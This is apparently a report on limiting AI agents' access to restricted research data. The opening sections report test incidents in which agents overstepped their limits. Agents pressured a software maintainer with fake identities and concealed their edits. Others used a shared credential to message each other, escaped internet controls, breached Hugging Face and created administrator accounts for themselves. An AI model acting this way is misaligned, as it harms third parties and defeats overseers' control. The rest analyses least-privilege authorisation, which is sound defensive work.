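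AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

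The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI knew that the agents could reach the whole internet, so the access was foreseen, but it was excessive to the extent that the agents needed the internet only to download tools. Limiting them to a list of approved download sites might have prevented nearly all the actions, though it would have made the test less realistic. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already had finer network controls in all its other tests and is now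 adding them to this kind of test.

The agents' conduct mattered at least as much. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If all the models had similar internet access, as AISI's description suggests, access alone cannot explain the difference, and vetting the people who ran the test would not have revealed it.

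These rates are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid real people, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. But in some runs an agent overstepped despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

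In a further investigation published in October, AISI (2026) treats alignment failures, in which a model fails to act as intended and respect its limits, as a contributing cause. AISI also says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### A shared credential and a missed warning at OpenAI

The incident at OpenAI lasted longer and produced more warnings. OpenAI trained and tested agents in isolated environments, where they could download software packages from an internal store. By design, many of these training and testing runs shared the same credential for the store. Agents needed it to fetch packages, but it also let them leave files there. In May, some agents began using it to leave each other messages, such as requests for a file they needed for a task but could not find.

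The agents could do this without breaking into anything. They had write permission they did not need, and OpenAI had not expected them to use it that way. Workloads also shared the credential, so the credential alone did not show which agent had written a message.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using these messages and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents in a hacking test might well scan a network, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

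The store crashed on 4 July under the load from the agents. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and by 6 July they had removed the shared credential from new workloads. Incident response leaders still did not know how significant the messages were, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

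From 8 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence on 20 July linking its agents to the intrusion and stopped the tests, 23 days after the warning of 27 June. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created for themselves. None of these accounts would have appeared in a review of the access OpenAI had granted.

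The shared credential explains the first messages and helped agents take control of the store in June. It does not explain the July intrusion, because OpenAI had removed it from new workloads by then. That intrusion depended on software flaws, credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and agents willing to use both. Narrower permissions would have reduced the opportunities but might not have stopped agents that could find new flaws themselves.

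Earlier access may still have influenced later conduct. OpenAI says the research model behind much of the activity had been in training while the messages and the unintended internet access were available. The set-up also mattered, because some tasks in the test were impossible and OpenAI had removed the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of test by a factor of more than 100.

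The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This seems unlikely because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and AISI does not sell models.

Both incidents happened during hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Everyday research is very different, so the incidents do not show how often a researcher's agent will do something similar. The way staff responded to the alerts is more relevant to ordinary cases. AISI's staff saw data leaving the organisation and stopped everything within an hour. OpenAI's staff saw activity inside their own network, connected it to an approved test and let it continue. A researcher's agent also has an approved purpose, and security staff could easily accept that purpose as an explanation for whatever the agent reads.

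### Who the insider is

Under CISA's definition, the researcher is the insider and the agent is a tool. This is practical because a researcher can sign an agreement, attend training and explain what happened. Holding researchers responsible also gives them a reason to limit their agents. An agent cannot lose its job, and the organisation learns nothing about the agent's character by checking the researcher's background.

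Others, including Martin and Mercer, regard the agent itself as an insider. An agent has legitimate access, can navigate the organisation's systems and may take steps that nobody requested. AISI says that harm can arise when capable agents with privileged access exceed their authorised scope, even if nobody deliberately misuses them. On this view, a security team that considers only the researcher's intentions overlooks the agent as a source of risk. An agent produced the fake identities in AISI's test, although the people running the test had not intended this.

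The headline of CyberScoop's report on the DTEX test calls the agent a potential insider threat, but the article describes a breach by an insider who guides the tool.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an insider needs a motive of its own. AISI concluded that the agents acted "to complete the task" they had been given, so the institute's goal largely explains what they did. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. That fits the idea of an agent as a dangerous tool. But when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If a person did that, a security team would treat it as insider behaviour, whatever the person's aim.

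Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio gives a different answer in Zorz's article. He says responsibility stays with the organisation that deployed the agent and, within it, with the business leader who approved its use. The head of information security is responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly staff can stop it. He warns that when nobody else is named, security staff become responsible for other people's decisions by default.

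The word "insider" tends to combine the question of who should answer for the harm with the question of whose behaviour staff should watch. People should answer for the harm, because only they can change how the organisation grants access. But staff need to watch the agent as well as the researcher, which is one reason to give agents separate identities.

Calling the researcher the insider can also hide the organisation's mistakes. OpenAI had designed its workloads to share a credential, so no individual researcher made that choice. A university that gives every project member the same broad account has granted most of the excess access before anyone starts an agent.

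## Research environments that limit what an approved researcher can reach

Even if researchers and security staff can't foresee every exposure, an organisation can limit how much data there is to expose. Many institutions that hold health records do this with secure research environments, which are controlled computer systems where approved researchers analyse restricted data that may not leave without being checked. UK institutions usually call them trusted research environments. They existed before AI agents, but they also limit the damage a careless agent can do, because most of the data it might otherwise open is stored elsewhere.

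### From approval to a checked result

The operator of a secure research environment approves first the researcher and then the project. For example, researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English patient records, must pass a Safe Researcher course before they can view results, according to patient information from Clifton Rise Family Practice, a doctors' surgery. At the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which gives access to data from long-running population studies and linked records, staff review every project application and can ask for changes.

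The researcher then logs in to a workspace that holds only that project's data and the software to analyse it. The workspace has no open connection to the internet. To take out a table or chart, the researcher submits it to staff, who check that nobody could use it to identify a person in the data. When the project ends, the operator closes the researcher's access.

A workspace like this greatly reduces an agent's effective access. In the earlier example, an agent running under a researcher's account could reach 40 resources for a task that needed two. In a workspace containing only the dataset, the analysis code and an output folder, it could reach only those three. Excess access would fall from 38 resources to one, and unforeseen access from 37 to none. Even if the analysis code contained an old key to a cloud account, the agent could not use it, because the workspace has no route to that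 account.

The workspace restricts access much less within a project. An agent that needs five columns of a table can still read the other 200. Few networks are completely closed, because researchers need software packages and updates. OpenAI's agents used one such opening, a package store, to leave each other messages.

### Which of the Five Safes an agent unsettles

Many secure research environments follow the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics. Lifebit's *What Is a Trusted Research Environment (TRE)?*, a guide from a company that sells such environments, lists its five parts, each of which stands for a question:

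- **Safe people:** will these researchers use the data properly?
- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe settings:** does the system prevent unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** how easily could someone identify a person from the records?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results identify anyone?

An agent complicates the question about people more than the others, because the organisation has vetted only the researcher, but the agent may now do most of the reading.

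*Appendix: Agentic AI Security Considerations*, part of an online guide to using AI in research, objects more broadly that the Five Safes assume a predefined series of steps and were not meant for systems that choose their own tools and data along the way. But researchers in secure environments have always chosen what to open as they worked. The framework allows for this by requiring an approved person and a closed setting. A closed setting also limits an agent, provided the model runs inside it. If the model runs on an outside provider's computers, everything the agent reads leaves the environment without an output check, so the setting is no longer safe.

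Agents could also make outputs harder to check. Suppose one table shows 41 patients with a rare condition, and a second table shows 40 because it leaves out people over 90. Each looks harmless alone, but together they reveal that exactly one person over 90 has the condition. OpenSAFELY acknowledges in its data access policy that small differences between successive outputs are difficult to control. An agent can easily produce 50 versions of a table, and a request to release them all would create 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs to compare.

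### OpenSAFELY and its dummy data

OpenSAFELY is stricter than an ordinary workspace because its researchers never browse the patient records. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the University of Oxford group behind the system, researchers write code to select and analyse the data they need, and test it on their own computers using randomly generated dummy data. They then put the code on GitHub and submit it as a job. OpenSAFELY runs the job in the secure data centres where the records are already held, and a public web page shows who requested it and when.

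When the job finishes, the researcher can view the summary results and log files inside the secure environment, using a tool called Airlock. At least two trained people must check any result before it leaves. The researcher cannot view individual records at any stage, even with names removed, and loses access to the secure environment when the project finishes.

An agent on the researcher's own computer could therefore see the code, the dummy data, descriptions of the database tables and any released results. It could also see whatever else is on that computer, since OpenSAFELY does not limit access there. If the agent could submit jobs through the researcher's account, its code would run on real records, but the output would stay inside the secure environment.

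The researcher could still carry information out to the agent. If a job fails because the agent wrote faulty code, the obvious next step is to copy the error message from the log file and ask the agent to fix the problem. But the message may contain part of a patient's record if the code printed it when it failed. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* bans sharing unreleased results, including by transcribing them or using screen-sharing or recording software. This presumably rules out letting an agent take screenshots of Airlock, but a researcher may not think of an error message as a result.

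OpenSAFELY expects applicants to have experience with health records and strong programming skills, according to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). These skills are arguably more important when an agent writes the code, because the researcher has to notice if the code selects more patients or prints more detail than the study needs.

These protections cover researchers but not everyone who works on the system. A few of OpenSAFELY's developers can query patient records directly, with names and other direct identifiers removed. An agent using one of their accounts might be able to read records that no researcher can see, so developers need stricter rules on agents than researchers do.

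### Current rules on AI and restricted data

UK LLC's policy, last updated in May 2026, bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained or partly trained models and from taking any AI model out. They may still use AI methods inside the environment if these are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and unlikely to disclose anyone's data. In practice, the ban on bringing models in excludes agents, because an agent needs a language model and few research projects could train one from scratch. The ban on taking models out addresses the risk that a model trained on people's records will later reproduce some of those records.

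A UK LLC researcher who wants to add an AI model to an approved project needs new ethical approval, under a category for novel or contentious methods, and ultimately has to submit a new application. UK LLC describes its policy as cautious and expects to broaden what researchers may bring in.

OpenSAFELY's researchers may not run language models or other generative AI on patient data without exceptional permission, even if they do not plan to release the model. One reason is that there is no recognised way to judge whether releasing some types of model would disclose patient information. The policy covers the methods a study runs on the records, so it does not seem to prevent a researcher from using an agent to write ordinary statistical code with dummy data.

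The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to many collections of human genomic data. According to NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers who enter this data into public AI tools violate their data agreement. An agent that uses an outside provider's model could do this just by opening a file, and NIH makes no exception for accidents. It is less clear whether a tool still counts as public if the university has a private contract with the provider. Either way, researchers need NIH's written approval before they pass data to any organisation that their access request did not name.

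NIH also treats a model trained on this data as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may train one with NIH's permission, but may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH intends these rules to apply until it issues further guidance. In May 2025 NIH asked for ideas on preventing AI tools from leaking genomic data, and in December it published a draft policy covering controlled-access data more generally. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) responded in March 2026 by urging NIH to explicitly support AI development inside controlled-access environments.

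The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out its early thoughts on agents in 2026. Its examples of poorly implemented systems include those "connected to databases not needed for their tasks". It also warns that agents may process more personal information than their instructions require, and that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. The ICO was not writing specifically about research and set no new rules, but it holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. A university therefore could not assume that an agent's access was lawful just because the researcher was allowed to open the same database.

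### Keeping models out or running one inside

If an environment excludes models, its staff do not have to assess them or supervise what agents do. Exclusion may also help keep public trust, which is hard to regain. The Bennett Institute notes that three million people opted out of having their records used in research after earlier attempts to collect health data centrally.

Much of the burden of excluding agents falls on researchers, who have to do slow work by hand that an agent could speed up. Some may also be tempted to describe the data to an outside chatbot or paste an error message into it, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

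The alternative is to run a model on computers inside the environment, so that nothing the agent reads goes to an outside provider. *Agentic coding without the cloud*, a 2026 study led from University College London, tested whether models that run on ordinary computers are good enough. The study used data from Next Steps, which has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already prepared this data by hand, writing thousands of lines of code to create 102 variables, so the team could compare the models' work with the researchers' own.

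In an article for DARE UK, a programme that supports research with sensitive data, the researchers report that the strongest models completed up to 87.9% of the tasks. Smaller models were much more likely to make silent errors, in which the code runs normally but gives wrong results. A researcher therefore has to spend some of the time saved checking the code. The results measure the code's accuracy, but not whether an agent would open data it didn't need.

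The article encourages operators of secure environments to offer local models. One of its authors is Andy Boyd of UK LLC, so there is interest in admitting models even at an institution that currently keeps them out.

Some environments already allow local models. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes a system that produces exercise plans from clinical and wearable-device data. Its developers ran the model Qwen3.5-9B inside the secure workbench of All of Us, a US health research programme, so participants' data stayed in the approved environment. They chose a small model partly because the computers there had limited memory and speed.

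Small models may need closer supervision. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was among the models that sometimes used a planted administrator credential. The result suggests that a small local model is safer in a workspace with one project's data, where a stray credential gives access to little, than on a server that many projects share. It does not show that Qwen3.5-9B misbehaved in the exercise system, where its job was much narrower.

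An operator can also assess the risk of each model before considering it for release. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes how Dementias Platform UK, which provides data for dementia research, does this for models trained on its data. The platform also developed a way to host models securely so that others can test them without seeing the data. Case-by-case assessment is less restrictive than UK LLC's ban on taking models out, but staff need time and expertise for each assessment. The assessment also deals mainly with what a finished model might reveal, while an agent can cause problems when it is still working.

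Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the national institute for health data science, plans to develop common guidelines for AI in secure research environments during 2026–27 and test them in a few of those environments. Operators may need the guidelines soon, because suppliers have begun to offer environments with built-in AI agents. Lifebit says it launched one in January 2026.

### Model weights and research methods at AI laboratories

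AI laboratories have to protect model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and research methods, such as a more efficient way to train, but their own researchers need to work with both. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to describe five levels of security for weights. Level 3 is the first intended to stop insiders. RAND focuses on deliberate theft but notes that much of the insider risk comes from people who mean no harm.

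Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, describe five similar levels for research methods. The measures in the two reports limit staff as well as outsiders, but only some would also limit an agent working for an authorised researcher:

| Measure | Effect on authorised staff | Effect on their agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface to the weights | Can work with the weights but not easily copy them | Same, if the agent has no other route |
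| Hardware limit on output speed | Copying the weights takes a long time | Same |
| Approval by more than one person | Cannot take a sensitive step alone | Same, unless the agent can also approve |
| Separate compartments for research projects | Can open only their own projects | Same, unless the agent has wider access than its user |
| Ban on outside AI coding assistants | Cannot send code to an outside provider this way | Excludes agents that rely on outside models |
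| Vetting, training and confidentiality agreements | Know the rules and have reasons to follow them | No direct effect |

The limit on output speed works because weights are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware can output only 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take a person or an AI agent two million seconds, or about 23 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it.

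A limit on transfer speed does not protect research methods, because a page describing one is only a few kilobytes and would get through in a fraction of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, so that each researcher can see only the methods they need. An AI assistant can undermine these if it has access to all of the company's code. A researcher who asks it for help with an ordinary problem might receive a suggestion based on a secret project, and so learn something the access rules were meant to keep from them, perhaps without realising it. To prevent this, the assistant must have no more access than the person using it.

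Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, at level 4, the operating system mark sensitive files and anything derived from them, and block attempts to save marked data in unapproved places. This would help against an agent that copies a file to an unapproved place. But an agent can also describe a method in its own words, so the system would have to mark everything the agent writes after reading a sensitive file, which might include a lot of harmless work.

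Level 4 also rules out coding assistants that send data to outside companies. This is a smaller problem for an AI laboratory than for a university, because the laboratory can run its own strongest models internally. However, those models may carry their own risks. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, point out that companies use the most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them to the public. They think the industry's current security is probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and expect that future internal models could learn harmful behaviour.

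Stronger security also makes research slower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints at level 3 and major changes to how laboratories work at levels 4 and 5. Their experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify this. Only one of the 20 experts at the workshop behind the report had expertise in AI research, so the group may have had limited knowledge of how the restrictions would affect researchers' daily work.

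The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 also disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Agents complicate any such limit because they can gain access through an authorised person's account without appearing on the list of authorised users. If a laboratory authorises 30 people and each runs five agents this way, 150 agents may also have access.

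## Giving an agent its own narrow, temporary access

A secure research environment limits the data an agent can reach, but many researchers run agents on ordinary computers. There, an agent running under the researcher's account has all of that account's permissions. An organisation can instead give the agent its own identity, grant it access for one task and withdraw that access when the task ends.

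### Combining three limits

An agent should be able to take an action only if the researcher may take it, the organisation lets this agent take it, and the task needs it. Let R, A and T be the sets of permissions that meet these three conditions. The agent should receive their intersection, meaning only the permissions that appear in all three sets:

grant = R ∩ A ∩ T

The researcher's account can read, change and delete 40 resources, so R contains 120 permissions. Suppose the university has registered the agent for one study and lets it read that study's dataset, read the 25 repositories, and read and change the output folder, so A contains 28 permissions. Calculating averages needs only two permissions, reading the dataset and changing the output folder. Both are also in R and A, so the agent receives only those two.

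Without R, the agent could fetch data for someone who isn't allowed to see it. Suppose a student who lacks approval for the study can also send requests to the agent. If the data server checks only what the agent is allowed to do, the student can ask for patient records and get them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

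Without A, the university could not be stricter with software than with people. It might want a person to delete an old copy of a dataset or send a table to an approved collaborator, even though the researcher may be entitled to do either and a task may call for it. Without T, the agent would hold all 28 permissions that R and A share, including access to 25 repositories it does not need for calculating averages.

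T is the hardest of the three to establish, so a person or program has to estimate it. If the estimate wrongly includes a second restricted dataset, the agent still cannot open it, because that dataset is not in A. If the task does need something outside R or A, this agent cannot finish it for this researcher, and refusing access is correct.

The rule checks each permission separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination, such as reading a dataset and sending email. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a similar design that combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier that assesses the task, and a list of prohibited combinations. The list could stop an agent from holding both permissions in one session.

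### Registering the agent under its own name

Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data that nobody intended it to access. A separate identity also lets security staff distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's and suspend the agent without blocking the researcher.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. It recommends that an agent's identity record include who runs the agent, who authorised it, which tools it has, what it may do and until when. It also recommends that organisations keep the records of retired agents so that investigators can trace old actions.

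The record has to include the agent's tools as well as its model. An agent approved to read a calendar can do much more if it later gains an email tool, even though nobody has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes what one does. This would cover the connectors that researchers add after security staff have approved an agent.

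Systems usually give an agent two credentials, because it must prove its identity to get a credential but seems to need one to do so. The first proves only which program is running and gives no access to data. The second gives access, and the agent receives it only after the system has checked the user, the organisation's policy and the request.

Giving an agent its own identity is not enough if the organisation attaches broad, permanent permissions to that identity. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main cloud providers can already identify an agent and restrict the kinds of tools it may use. But the service that handles a request typically receives only the agent's identity, not what the person behind it has delegated, so it can check A but has too little information to check R or T.

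### Issuing a token that names both

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. An extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, can produce a token that names both the researcher and the agent. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher signs in and receives a token that identifies them.
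2. The agent's software proves its own identity and receives a second token.
3. The software sends both to an authorisation server, as the "subject token" and the "actor token", and states what access it wants.
4. The server checks the request against the organisation's rules and issues a new token for the agent.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the researcher. Organisations should avoid this for agents, because the log would again not show whether the researcher or the agent acted.

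For the averages task, assume that one data server holds both the dataset and the output folder. The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | University authorisation server | Shows who issued the token |
| `sub` | Researcher 117 | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | Study agent 42 | Names the agent that is acting |
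| `aud` | Study data server | Names the server that should accept the token |
| `authorization_details` | Read dataset B; write to output folder B | Lists the two permissions |
| `iat` | 10:00 | Gives the time of issue |
| `exp` | 11:00 | Gives the time of expiry |
| `jti` | Task 9031 | Identifies this token in logs and cancellations |

With this token as its only access, the agent can reach two resources instead of 40, so its excess access falls from 38 resources to none. Its unforeseen access also falls from 37 resources to none if the researcher reads the two-line list.

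The `authorization_details` field comes from a separate extension, RFC 9396. Ordinary OAuth tokens list scopes instead, and a scope such as "files.read" usually doesn't specify which files, for what purpose or how many times. Services often offer nothing narrower. *OAuthHub*, a study of 62 apps from Google's marketplace, suggests that Google's scopes are too coarse for some of them, so the apps have to fetch more data than they need and filter it afterwards. The university can enforce a narrow token on its own data server, but with an outside service it is limited to what the provider supports.

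Token exchange (RFC 8693) defines how to request and issue tokens, but it does not require the authorisation server to calculate R ∩ A ∩ T. A badly configured server could therefore issue a token that names both parties correctly but still covers all 40 resources. A narrow token also does not remove the agent's other access. If the agent runs under the researcher's account on a laptop with old keys stored on it, it can still use those keys.

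An agent may also pass part of the task to a sub-agent, which should get less access than the agent itself has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that predicts what access a coding task will need before the agent has read any files or tool output. This prediction sets a ceiling for the whole task, and sub-agents can only receive access within it. Because the ceiling is set first, text that the agent reads later cannot influence it. But the files may reveal a genuine need that nobody could have predicted.

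### Ending the access with the task

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten token works, but it rarely matches the length of the task. A token that expires at 11:00 remains valid for 48 minutes too long if the agent finishes the averages at 10:12, and expires partway through if the work takes until 11:30. The agent's software should report when the task is complete so that the authorisation server can cancel the token, with the expiry time as a fallback.

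Cancellation takes effect immediately only if the data server checks with the authorisation server that each token is still valid. Many servers save time by checking only the token's signature and expiry time, so they would keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires at 11:00. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay, but renewing tokens more often adds work for the servers.

*CreepScope* (2026), which measures the access that remains after an agent has used it, distinguishes between authorising a single action and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission exists. An agent could be authorised to make every call and still violate least privilege because nobody withdrew its access when the task ended. Surapani and colleagues also list cancelled work, a leaked credential, unusual activity, and a change to the agent's model or instructions as reasons to withdraw access.

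Cancelling the token does not erase what the agent has already read. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose separating a permanent agent, which knows the user's details, from temporary agents that each handle one task. A filter gives each temporary agent only the data its task requires, and the system discards the agent when the task ends. An agent that has read restricted records would therefore be gone before the next task begins, although copies of the records could survive in logs or at the model provider.

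### Five levels at which to cut access

The token in the example limits which resources the agent can use, but Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an organisation can apply least privilege. For the averages task they would work like this:

- **Tool inventory:** the agent sees a tool for reading data and one for saving files, but no email tool.
- **Invocation:** it can use a tool only when the current step requires it, so it cannot read the dataset again once it has the averages.
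- **Argument:** it can pass the reading tool the name of dataset B, but not the names of the other two datasets.
- **Data:** the server returns only the columns needed for the averages and leaves out names and addresses.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that draws a chart receives the averages, but no access to the patient records.

The data level matters most for confidentiality, but limiting access there requires someone to work out which columns the averages depend on. Researchers have tried several ways to automate such decisions, which differ in the evidence used to judge what the task needs.

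### Defining permissions on the data: AC4A

Sharma and Grossman built AC4A to limit permissions to parts of an application. The application's developer must describe its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, might be divided into years, months and days. The developer also defines the possible actions and writes two functions. One determines which permissions a call requires, and the other subtracts those the user has already granted.

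When the agent makes a call, AC4A calculates what access the call needs, subtracts each permission the agent already has, and allows the call if nothing is left. Suppose the user has let the agent read the calendar for June 2026. A request to read July fails because the permission covers only June, and a request to add an event on 29 June fails because the permission covers only reading. For research data, the tree could run from study to dataset to table to column, so access could be limited to particular parts of the data.

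Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. It then needed another permission to read the credit card. The researchers also triggered requests that AC4A should block, and it blocked them. These demonstrations show that the design works in a few cases, but they do not establish an error rate.

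The main weakness is that people have to write and maintain the descriptions. If the calendar's function reports that a call needs only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will let the agent see both. On web pages, anything unlabelled is visible by default, so a redesigned page could expose data that AC4A used to hide. Even when the descriptions are correct, an agent allowed to see only this week's events may learn about next week's from an entry marked "weekly".

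AC4A also leaves others to decide which permissions a task needs. A language model can suggest them from the user's request, and in a mode called "YOLO" the system grants the suggested permissions without asking. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" except for keeping a log.

### Deriving permissions from planned tool calls: MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the agent listing the tool calls it plans to make. It then uses the services' public documentation to find which scopes would permit each call. It weights each scope by the number of operations it permits, and searches for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call on the list.

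Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can open more operations than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has two calls. Scope X permits the first call and opens 5 operations, scope Y permits the second and opens 4 others, and scope Z permits both and opens 7. X and Y are the narrowest scopes for their own calls but together open 9 operations, so MiniScope would choose Z. Choices between scopes are common, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

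MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent does not already have. The user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. The agent receives a session token, while MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the user's permissions cover. Temporary permissions expire when the session ends.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's choices with those of five language models asked to pick the smallest sufficient scopes. A language model wrote the test requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The commercial models matched MiniScope in 70–83% of cases and the open ones in 20–34%. In the worst group of tests, a model's choices permitted on average 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's. This is a good reason not to let a language model choose scopes by itself if an exact calculation is available.

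They also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six with more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The product described the connector as read-only, but a researcher who trusted that description would have unknowingly allowed it to change and delete email.

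MiniScope's main failure is that it does not restrict what the agent does within a scope. A scope that lets the agent read one email usually lets it read the whole mailbox. MiniScope also finds the smallest access the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the task needs. If the agent adds an unnecessary mailbox search to its plan, MiniScope will calculate the scope for that search and rely on the user to refuse it.

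There may not be a single smallest set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. One set might let the agent read more files while another lets it change more of them, and counting operations treats both kinds of excess as equally serious. For restricted data, an organisation would probably want to treat reading confidential files as much more serious than changing the agent's own output.

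### Deriving limits from the written request: PAuth

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that tries to authorise the exact actions a request implies. PAuth starts with the user's signed request and descriptions of the available tools. Each service involved uses a language model to translate the request into simple code. Fixed rules then extract from this code the calls that the service should expect, along with any conditions.

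One of their examples is a request to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 and signs this figure so that the agent cannot alter it. The bank therefore expects a payment of $300 to the card company. If the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else, the bank asks the user to confirm. An ordinary transfer permission would have allowed either payment. The agent keeps no permission once the task is complete.

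Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 harmless tasks, such as paying bills and arranging meetings. They also created 634 calls that departed from these tasks by changing an amount, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. When the requests were fully specified, all 100 tasks ran without interruption and PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls. PAuth stops a call by asking the user about it, so users who approve most prompts might still let some wrong calls through.

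The researchers had clarified the vaguer requests. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. The other 29 left something out or referred to details in a file or message. One asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" without saying which ones.

Ambiguity is likely to be a bigger problem in research, where people often don't know in advance what an analysis will require. PAuth also can't predict text that a language model has to write. It could check simple arithmetic, such as averages, but it would prompt the user before the agent saved a paragraph interpreting them. It therefore seems better suited to routine data transfers than to open-ended analysis.

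Every service also needs the text of the request to check it. This could be a problem if the request itself is confidential, for example because it mentions an unpublished finding or a small group of patients.

### Predicting the user's answer

Another approach is to predict the user's permission decisions and make them on the user's behalf. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request to share a type of data, participants chose "always", "this time", "not this time" or "never". Some requests included data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this might happen.

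The prediction system gives a language model a person's previous answers, age, education and attitudes to privacy, together with the answers of similar people. The model predicts whether the person would allow the new request and gives a confidence level for its prediction. The researchers tested the system on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants, each time using questions that it had not seen.

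The predictor got 85.1% of the decisions right. But participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so allowing every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without a person's previous answers, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than allowing everything. With answers to between one and four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The more serious error is sharing data that the person wanted to keep private. The system did this for 15.2% of the refusals, or about 350 of 2,319. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident, but it then answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

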